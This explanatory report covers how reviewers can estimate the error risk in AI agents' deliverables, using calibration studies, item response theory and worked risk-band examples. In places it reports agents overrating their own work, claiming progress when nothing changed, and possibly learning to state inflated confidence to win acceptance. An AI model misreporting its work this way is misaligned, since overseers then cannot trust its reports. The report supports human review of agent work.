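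Telling an agent about its past failures can have an effect similar to recalibration. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Each model could see how its earlier contracts had turned out, and it could complete about half of the contracts it was offered. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. But its AUROC did not improve, so it became more cautious without getting better at telling which contracts it could complete. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and made almost no profit. Every model still predicted a success rate above 50%, even after failing about half the time.

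### Where stated confidence ranks work well

Stated confidence can rank work much better than it did for Kaddour and colleagues. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on three sets of difficult research questions, with eight runs per question. The confidence agents stated at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.87 for the three models tested.

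The difference may come from what the agent could check. An agent searching for a person who fits five clues can see whether its answer fits all five, and an agent at a command line can run a program to see whether it works. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, the estimating agents could only read the code, and hidden tests decided whether it was correct. If this explanation is right, confidence should be more informative when the agent has tested its result against the requirements the reviewer cares about.

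Halfway through a research run, the average AUROC was no higher than 0.60. Agents often change their line of search, so an early estimate may describe an approach they later drop. Confidence at the last step was 15 points higher than earlier in the run when the answer was right, and 6 points lower when it was wrong. This supports asking for an estimate when the agent hands over its work, even if an earlier one is available.

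Even at the end, the agents were badly overconfident. In the longer research runs, their average stated confidence was 65% and their success rate 31%. The average rates that Li, Yu and colleagues report for two confidence thresholds imply roughly the following for every 100 runs:

| Stated confidence at the end | Runs | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Below 80% | 30 | 95% |
| 80% to 89% | 24 | 79% |
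| 90% or more | 46 | 32% |

A stated confidence below 80% was a very strong sign of failure. Answers that agents rated at 90% or more were wrong 32% of the time, roughly half the overall failure rate of 62%, but an inherent risk of 32% still calls for a thorough review.

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, concludes that stated confidence is useful for ranking but cannot serve as a probability without correction. The study tested five models on simulated shopping, household and website tasks. GPT-5.1's predicted confidence exceeded its success rate on every benchmark, with calibration errors from 0.24 to 0.66.

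The ranking was not reliable on every type of task, though. With the simplest prompt, GPT-5.1's final confidence had an AUROC of 0.86 for shopping and 0.85 for household tasks, but 0.42 for website tasks, slightly worse than guessing. On the household tasks, ranking the runs from shortest to longest gave an AUROC of 0.96. Before relying on confidence, a reviewer should check that it ranks runs better than the number of steps does.

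Matsnev also had agents rate separately how sure they were of an action and how much the request left unspecified. A single low score doesn't show whether the task is hard or the instructions are vague. In household tasks with details deliberately removed, the separate ratings made agents much better at recognizing when to ask for clarification. Agents completed slightly fewer tasks when they had to report more at each step (27.0%, down from 28.6%), but a difference that small could be chance.

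### Are newer models better judges of their own work?

Most of the models above are out of date, but the newer results show much the same problem. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open geometry conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. They removed 13, mostly because someone had already solved them or the statement was faulty. On the other 87, the model predicted an average success rate of 61.7% but solved only nine, or 10.3%.

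Choosing problems this way exaggerates overconfidence, because the model is most likely to pick the ones whose difficulty it has underestimated. The same can happen when an agent chooses its own tasks from a backlog.

The AUROC was 0.71, but with only nine successes, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9. The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures for which it stated a confidence of 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. That difference is useful to a mathematician deciding what to attempt, but a reviewer would still need to check both groups very thoroughly, because their failure rates were 76% and 93%.

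*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), a study of how well agents judge time, includes an appendix that compares four models' ratings of their own work with their actual scores. Each model had to rebuild a program from scratch and then rate the result from 0 to 100 without seeing the tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by about 20 points on average, and their ratings had little relation to their actual scores. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated its work, sometimes giving a rating in the mid-90s to work that scored below 50.

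Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its own score, typically by more than 10 points. This may not mean that it judges its own limits better, because its average score of 96.8% left almost no room for overconfidence. On one of the hardest programs, both Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol detected that the work had gone badly but still estimated their scores at about 70, when the real scores were 7 and 14.5.

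More honest reporting doesn't guarantee accurate confidence, because an agent can report exactly what it did and still be wrong about whether it worked. *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi's commentary on Anthropic's system card for that model (the company's report on its abilities and safety), describes honesty in agent work as much improved. Yet Opus 4.8 is one of the models that overrated its programs by about 20 points.

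The same problem arises when the deliverable is a set of actions. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on simulated household tasks in which some actions failed without an error message and completed steps were sometimes undone. Agents often reported progress when nothing had changed, and failed to notice when completed steps had been undone. Similarly, a customer-service agent could report a refund as complete because it had pressed the button. The tested agents' stated confidence still helped somewhat in telling their right judgements from their wrong ones.

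### Training agents to predict failure

Most of these agents had not been specifically trained to estimate their chances of success. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to do this in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The agent attempted each task several times and stated its confidence at every step. After each attempt, the main calibration reward for a step was 1 minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. This reward favours accurate estimates. If the true chance of success is 20%, an agent that states 20% earns 0.84 on average, while one that states 80% earns 0.48.

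The calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Hathidara points out that much of the improvement came from learning the base rate. Only about 6% of the steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%.

The ranking also improved, which lower average confidence alone could not have caused. The pooled AUROC over the first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

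But the agent did not get better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. The within-task AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, with no clear improvement on directly comparable tasks. Instead, the agent had learned to recognize, from the start, the tasks it would probably fail. In TextWorld, another set of text games, the within-task ranking did improve over the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over the whole attempt.

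The trained confidence would be most useful to a reviewer on tasks where the agent has no track record, because it might replace some of the missing information about difficulty. It would add less if the reviewer already knew how often the agent fails that kind of task. These were small models playing text games, so it is unclear whether the method works as well for a large coding or research agent.

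### Can an agent be a neutral witness?

Reviewers have reason to be sceptical of an agent's stated confidence, much as auditors are sceptical of what managers tell them. If people or automated graders reward work that looks finished, the agent may learn to present doubtful work confidently. Matsnev also suggests that once an agent has chosen an action, it tends to justify the choice instead of criticizing it.

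The evidence that models favour their own work is mixed. Kaddour and colleagues had two models judge solutions to 25 tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own solutions 23 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro's, but Gemini also rated GPT's solutions higher, by 19 points. GPT's solutions succeeded more often in the main experiment, so both preferences may partly reflect quality. Both models were also overconfident about each other's work, so favouring their own work can't be the main cause of overconfidence.

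Barkan and colleagues also found that models' decisions to accept contracts were broadly consistent with their stated chances of success. A model exaggerating its confidence to please the user might have turned down more of the contracts it claimed it could complete. This suggests that the models were misjudging their chances rather than hiding more accurate estimates. But the test covered short tasks and older models, so it doesn't rule out exaggeration by a current agent.

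Better training can remove the reward for sounding confident, but how well this works depends on the grader. Suppose an agent's work is right 60% of the time, and the grader passes all of the correct work and 40% of the bad work. The agent earns the highest reward by stating its chance of passing, which is 76% (60% + 40% × 40%). That is 16 points higher than its chance of being right. The errors a grader misses are often hard for a reviewer to spot too.

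A company could create the same problem by reviewing deliverables less closely when the agent says it is confident. Reviewers would then find fewer errors in those deliverables and accept more of them, so training the agent on which deliverables are accepted would reward it for stating high confidence. Thorough checks of a random sample of confident work reduce this problem, and training should not reward the agent for using stated confidence to gain acceptance.

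Even a perfectly neutral agent can't report a problem it hasn't detected. It may be right to report high confidence that its spreadsheet adds up, but have no information that the finance team uses a different exchange rate. Stated confidence is therefore least useful for errors caused by unwritten rules, outdated knowledge or a misunderstanding of what the user wanted.

### When confidence should change a risk rating

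Without a log of how well an agent's confidence has matched its results, a reviewer should raise the risk rating when the agent reports low confidence but should not lower it when the agent reports high confidence. Mistaken doubt takes up some of the reviewer's time, while mistaken confidence may let an error through. A specific warning, such as that the agent could not run the tests or had to guess a figure, deserves more weight than a percentage because the reviewer can act on it.

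With a log, confidence can move the rating in both directions. Suppose an agent has handed over 200 similar deliverables, the reviewer has checked them all equally carefully, and 40 were wrong:

| Stated confidence | Deliverables | Wrong | Inherent risk | Allowable detection risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 80% | 40 | 16 | 40% | 12.5% |
| 80% or more | 160 | 24 | 15% | 33% |
| All | 200 | 40 | 20% | 25% |

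This two-way split has an AUROC of only 0.63, but it still identifies a group that needs much closer review. The reviewer uses each group's logged failure rate, so it doesn't matter that the agent's confidence percentages are too high. Two failure rates are also easier to estimate than a full curve when the log is small.

The log needs to be large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation for the difference. With a quarter as many deliverables and the same proportions, 4 of 10 doubtful ones and 6 of 40 confident ones would be wrong. Even if stated confidence were unrelated to errors, a difference at least that large in the expected direction would occur about one time in ten.

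The reviewer should ask for the estimate at the same point and in the same words each time, because Kaddour and colleagues' results changed with both timing and wording. The reviewer could also test whether confidence still separates good work from bad among tasks of the same kind and length, since the rating already accounts for those two factors.

Reviewers need to start a new log for each new model. A reviewer who had learned to subtract 20 points from Opus 4.8's confidence scores would have made Opus 5's scores less accurate, because Opus 5's were already too low.

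## How well do combined predictors work on tasks no agent has tried?

A reviewer who has never given an agent a particular kind of task has no failure rate for it and has to estimate one from the task's features. Researchers have combined dozens of these features into a single estimate of difficulty, mostly using item response theory.

### Placing agents and tasks on one scale

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where examiners often have to compare students who answered different questions. It gives each agent an ability and each task a difficulty on the same scale, and predicts success from the gap between them. The simplest version, the Rasch model, is:

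chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

An agent has a 50% chance of completing a task whose difficulty equals its ability. Each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the odds of failure by about 2.7.

In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) fitted this model to public results from four coding benchmarks. They treated an agent's ability as the sum of a score for its language model and a score for its scaffold. GPT-5.2 scored 2.70 and the scaffold mini-SWE-agent scored −0.46, so together they have an ability of 2.23. The formula gives this agent very different chances on tasks of average difficulty from two of the benchmarks:

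- On SWE-bench Pro, the average difficulty is 0.41. The gap is 1.83, so the agent fails 14% of the time. With a 5% target and no reliance on existing checks, the allowable detection risk is 36%.
- On GSO, where agents have to make software run faster, the average difficulty is 2.91. The gap is −0.67, so the agent fails 66% of the time and the allowable detection risk is 8%.

Both failure rates are too low for the full benchmarks, because the fit left out tasks that no agent had solved.

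METR's time-horizon curve uses the same formula, with human time as the only feature. Task difficulty is β × ln(human time), and agent ability is β × ln(50% horizon). Item response theory allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty.

The method also works on current agents. *CWE-bench* (2026) fitted a Rasch model to agents' results on 250 security tasks, which each agent attempted four times. On the task of median difficulty, the model predicted a 77% chance of success for the strongest group of agents, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and 42% for the weakest. On 66 of the tasks, it predicted that even the strongest agent would fail more than half the time.

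### Giving an untried task a difficulty

These difficulties come from past attempts, which a new task doesn't have. Ge and colleagues therefore predicted difficulty from the task's features:

1. They fitted the model to tasks that agents had already attempted, which gave each of those tasks a difficulty.
2. They had Claude Opus 4.6 rate each task, mostly from 1 to 5, on questions such as how much specialized knowledge it needs and how hard the result is to verify. GPT-5.4 explored the code repository and rated its size and how spread out the solution was likely to be.
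3. They used ridge regression to find the weighted sum of ratings that best predicted the known difficulties. This method penalizes large weights, so it is less likely to learn chance patterns.
4. They applied the same weights to a new task and put the resulting difficulty into the formula.

For example, suppose a task's difficulty is −2, plus 0.6 for each point it is rated on code to understand and 0.4 for each point on specialized knowledge (these weights are invented). A task rated 3 on code and 4 on knowledge has a difficulty of −2 + 1.8 + 1.6 = 1.4, and an agent with an ability of 2.2 has a 31% chance of failing it.

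Ge and colleagues also tried embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text. The table shows the AUROC when they combined embeddings with the ratings. The baseline uses only each agent's average success rate. The ceiling relies on hindsight, because it uses difficulties fitted to the same outcomes it predicts.

| New tasks from | Baseline | With task features | Ceiling |
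|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |

The features covered about half of the distance from baseline to ceiling on SWE-bench Verified, and 30% to 41% of it on the others.

However, some of these features describe the correct solution. Ge and colleagues also measured the AUROC as they gave the rating models more information, using ratings alone:

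| Information available | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | 0.786 | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.789 |
| + repository | 0.797 | 0.735 | 0.713 | 0.796 |
| + tests | 0.833 | 0.748 | 0.728 | 0.797 |
| + correct solution | 0.845 | 0.750 | 0.774 | 0.799 |

Before an agent starts, a reviewer usually has only the request and the repository. On GSO, predictions based on those two inputs ranked tasks no better than the baseline. The SWE-bench Verified figures may also overstate how well the predictors work, because the model that rated the tasks may have memorized some of their solutions.

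### When the agent is new

Scoring models and scaffolds separately also helps when a familiar model is used with a different scaffold. For model-scaffold combinations missing from the data, Ge and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified, close to the ceiling of 0.949. The difficulty of the tasks in this test was already known. The method cannot rate a new model or scaffold. Many scaffold scores are also rough, because 46 of the 72 scaffolds appeared only once in the data.

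The predicted ability of a new combination was off by 0.79 on average. An error of that size multiplies or divides the odds of failure by 2.2, so a true failure rate of 20% could be predicted as 10% or 36%. Testing the agent on about ten random tasks of known difficulty gave an equally good estimate of its ability.

### Why equal difficulties still score 0.715

Krsteski and Meyer got an AUROC of 0.715 by treating all tasks as equally difficult, using results from a mix of 497 agents. The agents attempted 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, including coding, mathematics, web navigation and office work.

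In item response theory, the AUROC is the chance that ability minus difficulty is larger for a random success than for a random failure. If all difficulties are equal, this is the chance that the success came from the abler agent. It usually did, because abler agents succeed more often.

For example, suppose two agents attempt the same tasks, and one succeeds 80% of the time and the other 20%. A random success comes from the stronger agent 80% of the time, and a random failure comes from the weaker one 80% of the time. A predictor based only on which agent is stronger ranks 64% of success-failure pairs correctly, ties on 32% and gets 4% wrong. Ties count as half, so its AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80.

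Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised the AUROC to 0.806, although this predictor can't rank tasks from the same benchmark. Shuffling the actual difficulties between tasks gave an AUROC of 0.610, which is worse than using no difficulties.

The AUROC of 0.841 on SWE-bench Verified should therefore be compared with the baseline of 0.718, not with 0.5. If abilities and difficulties are roughly bell-shaped and independent, a reviewer ranking one agent's work on different tasks would get an AUROC of about 0.79 with all the features and about 0.72 with only the request and the repository.

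A predictor can rank tasks well by risk and still give inaccurate failure rates. *DARE* (2026), a study of difficulty in code-repair tasks, notes that Ge and colleagues mainly tested how well their predictions separated successes from failures, and did not directly measure the error in predicted failure rates. In Al-Haque and Johnson's study, predicted pass rates were off by 28 percentage points on average, even when the predictor used features of the correct solution.

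### Moving to an unfamiliar kind of work

Ge and colleagues also trained on three benchmarks and predicted results on the fourth. Their best AUROC was 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro (baseline 0.571) and 0.743 on GSO (baseline 0.637), with ceilings of about 0.91.

Some of that gain may come from ranking the agents better. The baseline used each model's raw success rate on the other benchmarks, which varies with the benchmarks it had attempted, while item response theory corrects for their difficulty. In the earlier test on new tasks, predictions based only on each agent's average success rate on the same benchmark scored 0.656 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.718 on GSO. The sets of agents differed slightly, but the comparison suggests that knowledge of the tasks added only about 0.03 or 0.04.

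Krsteski and Meyer avoided this problem by leaving agents out of the score. Within each benchmark, they measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty, which is 1 if the predicted order is perfect and 0 if the prediction is useless. In the table, "familiar" means that the training data included other tasks from the same benchmark.

| Features | Familiar benchmark | Unseen benchmark |
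|---|---|---|
| Length of the task's text | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Embeddings | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| Token entropy | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| All features together | 0.399 | 0.225 |

Token entropy, which measures how uncertain a language model is about the next token, was the strongest single family of features. If the model gives each possible next token a probability p, the entropy is −Σ p ln p, which is 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely and 0.06 when one of two has a 99% chance. Krsteski and Meyer had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write out its reasoning about each task, then measured a small open model's entropy at each point in that text. Adding measures of how the entropy varied through the text worked better than using the average alone.

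A reviewer with some technical skill could do the same without access to the agent's internals, because a separate model takes the measurements. Krsteski and Meyer estimate that computing all their features takes about 4% as many tokens as running ten attempts at each task.

Performance also varied widely between unseen benchmarks. In a version of the test with different settings, the predictor ordered 68% of task pairs correctly on familiar benchmarks and 60% on unseen ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Its rank correlation on unseen benchmarks averaged 0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.26 between benchmarks. A more flexible statistical method did slightly better on familiar benchmarks (0.48) but much worse on unseen ones (0.13), probably because it learned patterns specific to the familiar benchmarks.

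The kind of work can matter more than the details of the task when predicting difficulty. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) predicted the difficulty of 9,299 tasks from embeddings of their descriptions and correct answers. Across all the benchmarks together, the rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty was 0.508, but using each benchmark's average difficulty as the prediction gave 0.465.

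Results are more encouraging for models that answer questions without acting as agents. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, had a language model rate 16,108 questions on 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of social science, and on how hard the answer was to guess. They trained a separate predictor for each of 15 models, so differences between models could not inflate the scores. The average AUROC was 0.84 on familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks, and the calibration error never exceeded 0.04. But each predictor covered questions from 20 benchmarks, so part of its score may come from telling easy benchmarks from hard ones.

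Their ratings also worked better on new benchmarks than predictors based on the wording of the questions. Ge and colleagues found that ratings worked better than embeddings on new benchmarks, and that adding embeddings to the ratings made the predictions worse. For unfamiliar work, a few ratings that a person can understand seem safer than a predictor that learns from the text.

### Tasks that are harder or easier than predicted

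Once agents have attempted a task, the gap between its actual and predicted difficulty (the residual) can point to something the features missed. Krsteski and Meyer give two examples from Django that OpenAI had already examined, measured in standard deviations from the benchmark's average difficulty:

- One task's request left out information that the tests required. Its actual difficulty was 1.46 and its predicted difficulty was 0.05, so it was 1.41 harder than expected. Agents succeeded 9% of the time.
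- OpenAI had found signs that models remembered the solution to the other. Its actual difficulty was −0.51 and its predicted difficulty was again 0.05, so it was 0.56 easier than expected. Agents succeeded 72% of the time.

The result for the broken task is fairly unusual. With a predictor this accurate, only about 6% of tasks should turn out at least that much harder than expected. But about a quarter should turn out easier than expected by at least as much as the remembered task was, so a residual of that size is little evidence of memorization.

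Residuals are calculated from past results, so they can't help rate an untried task. A reviewer can use large residuals to find unclear requests or faulty tests in an existing log, then correct those records before using them to estimate risk.

### How much do the other features add to length?

In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) found that the difficulty of METR's tasks rose linearly with the logarithm of human time, which accounted for 81% of the variation in difficulty. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time.

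Length probably explains less of the variation in a reviewer's queue, because METR's tasks range from single actions to a full day's work and a queue is likely to vary much less. If the spread of human time on the logarithmic scale were a third as wide, the variation that length explains would shrink to a ninth, from 81 parts to 9. The 19 parts due to everything else would stay the same, so length would account for only about a third of the variation (9 of 28).

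Length is also a weaker guide outside METR's suite. It accounted for 45% of the variation on Cybench, a set of security challenges, even though Liu and colleagues left out the tasks that no model solved. Among 1,676 tasks with human times in Krsteski and Meyer's data, the rank correlation between difficulty and human time was only 0.42.

Other features could therefore improve on predictions from task length, but these studies don't show by how much, because neither Ge and colleagues nor Krsteski and Meyer included human time among their features. A good estimate of human time already reflects some of those features, so they would probably add less to a prediction that uses the estimate than to one that doesn't.

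When nobody knows how long a task would take a person, a language model's estimate may not be accurate enough to use instead. Liu and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 to estimate this time from task descriptions. On SWE-bench Verified, the estimates were too close together to separate the longer tasks well. On Cybench, the estimates ranked the tasks in roughly the right order but were consistently too high.

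Even when a task's difficulty is known exactly, it predicts success less well for some kinds of work. Liu and colleagues used a version of the formula that multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty by a steepness, which sets how sharply success depends on difficulty. The steepness was 3.92 for METR's tasks and 1.10 for GDPval, a set of professional tasks from 44 occupations. If a task's difficulty is half a unit below the agent's ability, the predicted failure rate is 12% with METR's steepness and 37% with GDPval's. Noisy scoring may explain some of the difference, because a language model judged the GDPval work without seeing an expert's answer.

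### How good is the estimate for one agent?

Suppose an agent gets 50 of 100 deliverables wrong, and a reviewer has time to check 50 closely. If the agent fails exactly the harder half of the tasks and difficulties are roughly bell-shaped, Krsteski and Meyer's rank correlations imply:

| How the reviewer chooses | AUROC | Errors among the 50 checked |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.50 | 25 |
| By predicted difficulty, unfamiliar work | 0.61 | 29 |
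| By predicted difficulty, familiar work | 0.69 | 32 |
| By actual difficulty | 1.00 | 50 |

The predictions would do a little worse in practice, because real agents sometimes fail easy tasks and complete hard ones.

On familiar kinds of work, an advance estimate is accurate enough to decide which deliverables to check first, but not to justify skipping any, since 18 of the 50 errors would be in the half that the reviewer did not check closely. A predictor trained on one narrow kind of coding task might do slightly better, judging by the 0.72 estimated earlier for SWE-bench Verified.

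On unfamiliar work, the estimate is barely better than choosing at random, and Ge and colleagues describe their predictions for new benchmarks as a coarse first estimate. A reviewer will usually learn more by having the agent try some of the work and checking the results carefully. If 5 of 20 trial tasks fail, the 95% interval for the failure rate is wide, at 9% to 49%, but it is based on the actual work and is entirely above the 5% target.

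## How can a reviewer turn the estimates into a risk rating?

A risk rating combines the chance that a deliverable contains a serious error with the harm the error would do. A reviewer can work it out in six steps:

1. Find the closest usable record, ideally the agent's own checked work on similar tasks, and take its failure rate. Without such a record, the time-horizon curve can supply a rate for a task of that length.
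2. Convert the rate to odds of failure.
3. Multiply the odds by a factor for each way the task differs from those in the record: its length, novelty, environment and clarity.
4. Adjust for the agent's stated confidence only as far as a log supports it.
5. Convert the odds back to a probability, which is the inherent risk, and put a range around it.
6. Choose a target that suits the possible harm and divide it by the inherent risk. This gives the allowable detection risk, which determines the band.

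The evidence so far suggests rough sizes for some factors. With a slope of 0.8, each doubling of human time multiplies the odds of failure by 1.74. Moving from familiar public code to private code multiplies them by about 1.3 to 1.6. Each extra messiness point multiplies them by about 1.4, though that probably overstates the effect for current agents. The reviewer should leave out any factor that the record already reflects.

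The target depends on how much harm an undetected error would cause. If an undetected error costs $1,000, a reviewer who sets a 5% target accepts an expected loss of $50 per deliverable. To keep the expected loss at $50, the reviewer would use a target of 10% for a $500 error and 1% for a $5,000 error.

| Band | Allowable detection risk |
|---|---|
| Low | 50% or more |
| Moderate | 20% to 50% |
| High | 5% to 20% |
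| Very high | below 5% |

Another team could reasonably set these cut-offs differently. A 4% chance of a $5,000 error and a 20% chance of a $1,000 error fall in the same band because both allow a detection risk of 25%.

### Why length and complexity must not count twice

Long tasks usually involve more files, systems and steps than short ones. The failure rate for long tasks therefore already includes much of the effect of complexity, and a reviewer who adjusts for both in full counts the shared part twice. An invented log of 400 deliverables shows the size of the error:

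| Type of task | Deliverables | Wrong | Actual failure rate | Estimate with both adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, few files | 160 | 16 | 10% | 6% |
| Short, many files | 40 | 6 | 15% | 16% |
| Long, few files | 40 | 10 | 25% | 21% |
| Long, many files | 160 | 56 | 35% | 44% |

Across the log, 22% of deliverables are wrong, so the odds of failure are 0.28. Long tasks fail 33% of the time, which makes their odds 1.75 times as high. Tasks with many files fail 31% of the time, which makes their odds 1.59 times as high. For a long task with many files, a reviewer who applies both factors gets odds of 0.28 × 1.75 × 1.59 = 0.78, or a 44% chance of failure, but these tasks actually fail 35% of the time.

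The error is more dangerous for short tasks with few files, where the reviewer lowers the estimate twice and gets 6% instead of 10%. With a 5% target, this raises the allowable detection risk from 50% to 81%.

To avoid this, the reviewer can compare tasks that differ in only one respect. Across the whole log, the odds of failure are 3.0 times as high for tasks with many files as for tasks with few. Among tasks of the same length, they are only about 1.6 times as high.

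Real predictors overlap in the same way. Al-Haque and Johnson dropped nine of their original 63 features because the others largely duplicated them. Even then, the patch features alone or the repository features alone predicted success almost as well as both sets together. Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, predicted which code changes at Amazon Prime Video would cause incidents. Once they had measured the code's complexity, their predictions were no worse without the number of lines added and deleted.

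Researchers disagree about what this overlap means. *Does class size matter?* (2021) describes a study in which several measures of complexity predicted defects until the analysis controlled for code size. The researchers who ran the study recommended always controlling for size. Others replied that size may be part of how complexity leads to defects, in which case controlling for it hides a real effect. A reviewer who only wants a good prediction doesn't need to settle this, but should still count the overlap only once.

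*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes a study at Meta that started with almost 100 possible predictors of harmful code changes. Many were highly correlated, so the researchers kept one from each large correlated group and ended up with about a dozen. A reviewer can similarly treat human time as the main predictor and add a separate factor only for problems that a time estimate would miss, such as an unstated rule about which files are off limits.

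### A worked example

The three deliverables below, and all their figures, are invented. They come from the same agent.

The range around each estimate depends partly on the size of the record. If a record contains *w* wrong and *r* right deliverables, the true odds will probably lie within this factor of the estimate, in either direction:

spread = e^(1.96 × √(1/w + 1/r))

Each adjustment also has a spread, which the reviewer usually estimates by judgement. If the errors are independent, the reviewer can combine the spreads by taking their logarithms, squaring them, adding them up and taking the square root. The result is the logarithm of the total spread.

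The task is **a 20-minute configuration change in a familiar repository**, where the agent has made 60 similar changes. Careful checks found 3 of them wrong, so the odds of an error are 3 ÷ 57 = 0.053. Nothing about this change differs from the earlier ones. The agent says it is 99% confident, but three past errors are too few to show whether its confidence is informative. The inherent risk is 5%, with a spread of 3.2, so the range is 2% to 14%. The setting affects an internal dashboard, where mistakes are easy to notice and undo, so the target is 10%. Even at the top of the range, the allowable detection risk is 69%. The change is in the low band and needs only the minimum check.

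For a 3-hour feature in a private codebase, the closest record is 40 features in the same codebase, 10 of which were wrong. Those features typically took a person an hour and a half, half as long as this one, so the reviewer multiplies the odds of an error by 1.74 for length, with a spread of 1.5. The reviewer doesn't adjust for novelty because the record comes from the same private code.

The agent is 90% confident. Across the whole log, deliverables with that much confidence have 0.7 times the average odds of failure, mostly because they are shorter. Among tasks of similar length, the factor is 0.9, so the reviewer uses 0.9. The odds of failure are 0.333 × 1.74 × 0.9 = 0.52, which gives an inherent risk of 34%, with a range of 19% to 54%. With a target of 5%, the allowable detection risk is 15%, and the feature is in the high band.

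For **a 6-hour data migration across four systems with unclear instructions**, the log has only eight earlier migrations. Combining them with the agent's wider record, as in the earlier payment-service example, gives a failure rate of 29%, weighted as if it came from 16 tasks. Those migrations took about three hours each, so the length factor is again 1.74, with a spread of 1.5.

The four systems get no separate factor because the six-hour estimate already includes the work of handling them. The reviewer doubles the odds because the instructions don't specify which system is correct when two records conflict. The size of this effect is a guess, so the reviewer gives it a spread of 2. The resulting odds are 0.40 × 1.74 × 2 = 1.40, or an inherent risk of 58%. A mistake could overwrite customer records, so the target is 1%.

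| | Configuration change | Feature | Data migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in the record | 5% | 25% | 29% |
| Factor for length | 1 | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| Factor for unclear instructions | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Factor for stated confidence | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Inherent risk | 5% | 34% | 58% |
| Range | 2% to 14% | 19% to 54% | 27% to 84% |
| Target | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| Allowable detection risk | no limit | 15% | 1.7% |
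| Range | 69% to no limit | 9% to 27% | 1.2% to 3.7% |
| Band | Low | High | Very high |

Few reviewers could be confident of catching more than 98% of the serious errors in a migration. Changing the task before the agent starts would be better. Adding a rule for conflicting records would lower the inherent risk to 41%. Running the migration on a copy of the data would make mistakes easy to undo, which would justify a 10% target. Together, the two changes would raise the allowable detection risk from 1.7% to 24%, which is in the moderate band.

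### How software companies rank changes by risk

For years, software engineers have rated the risk of code changes before review, a practice called just-in-time defect prediction. *Raise or Check?* (2026) describes a widely used model with 14 measures in five groups: how widely a change spreads, its size, its purpose, the history of the files, and the developer's experience. To train such models, researchers commonly trace each bug fix back to the change that probably introduced the bug.

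*KG-Commit* (2026) explains that researchers also rank changes by the chance of a defect per unit of inspection effort. For example, a deliverable with a 40% inherent risk that takes an hour to check works out to 0.4 expected errors per hour. One with a 20% risk that takes 15 minutes works out to 0.8, so a reviewer short of time may do better to check it first. This assumes the errors are equally harmful and equally easy to find.

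Meta's Diff Risk Score predicts whether a code change will cause a serious incident for users. Abreu and colleagues replayed past changes to see how many such incidents Meta would have prevented by holding back the riskiest ones:

| Share of changes held back | Incidents caught at random | Logistic regression | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 18.7% | about 26% |
| 10% | 10% | 27.9% | about 42% |
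| 50% | 50% | 84.6% | about 89% |

The regression results imply an AUROC of about 0.70 or slightly higher, close to the 0.69 estimated earlier for predicted difficulty on familiar work. The ranking is useful, but the half of the changes ranked safer still caused about 15% of the incidents. The language model outperformed the regression only after training on past changes and their outcomes. Before that, it caught fewer incidents.

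According to Meta (2025), the score has helped the company end major code freezes, periods when developers could not release changes. Prime Video had a similar problem with freezes during live sports. Kurup and colleagues trained a classifier on 2,980 changes, 149 of which had caused incidents. It caught 79% of the harmful changes, and 93% of the changes it flagged were harmful. Related changes may have appeared in both the training and test data, which would make these figures too high. Claude Sonnet 4.5, given the same measurements and a few examples, caught 78%, but only 16% of the changes it flagged were harmful. A team with a record of past outcomes should therefore base its ratings on that record instead of just asking a language model for one.

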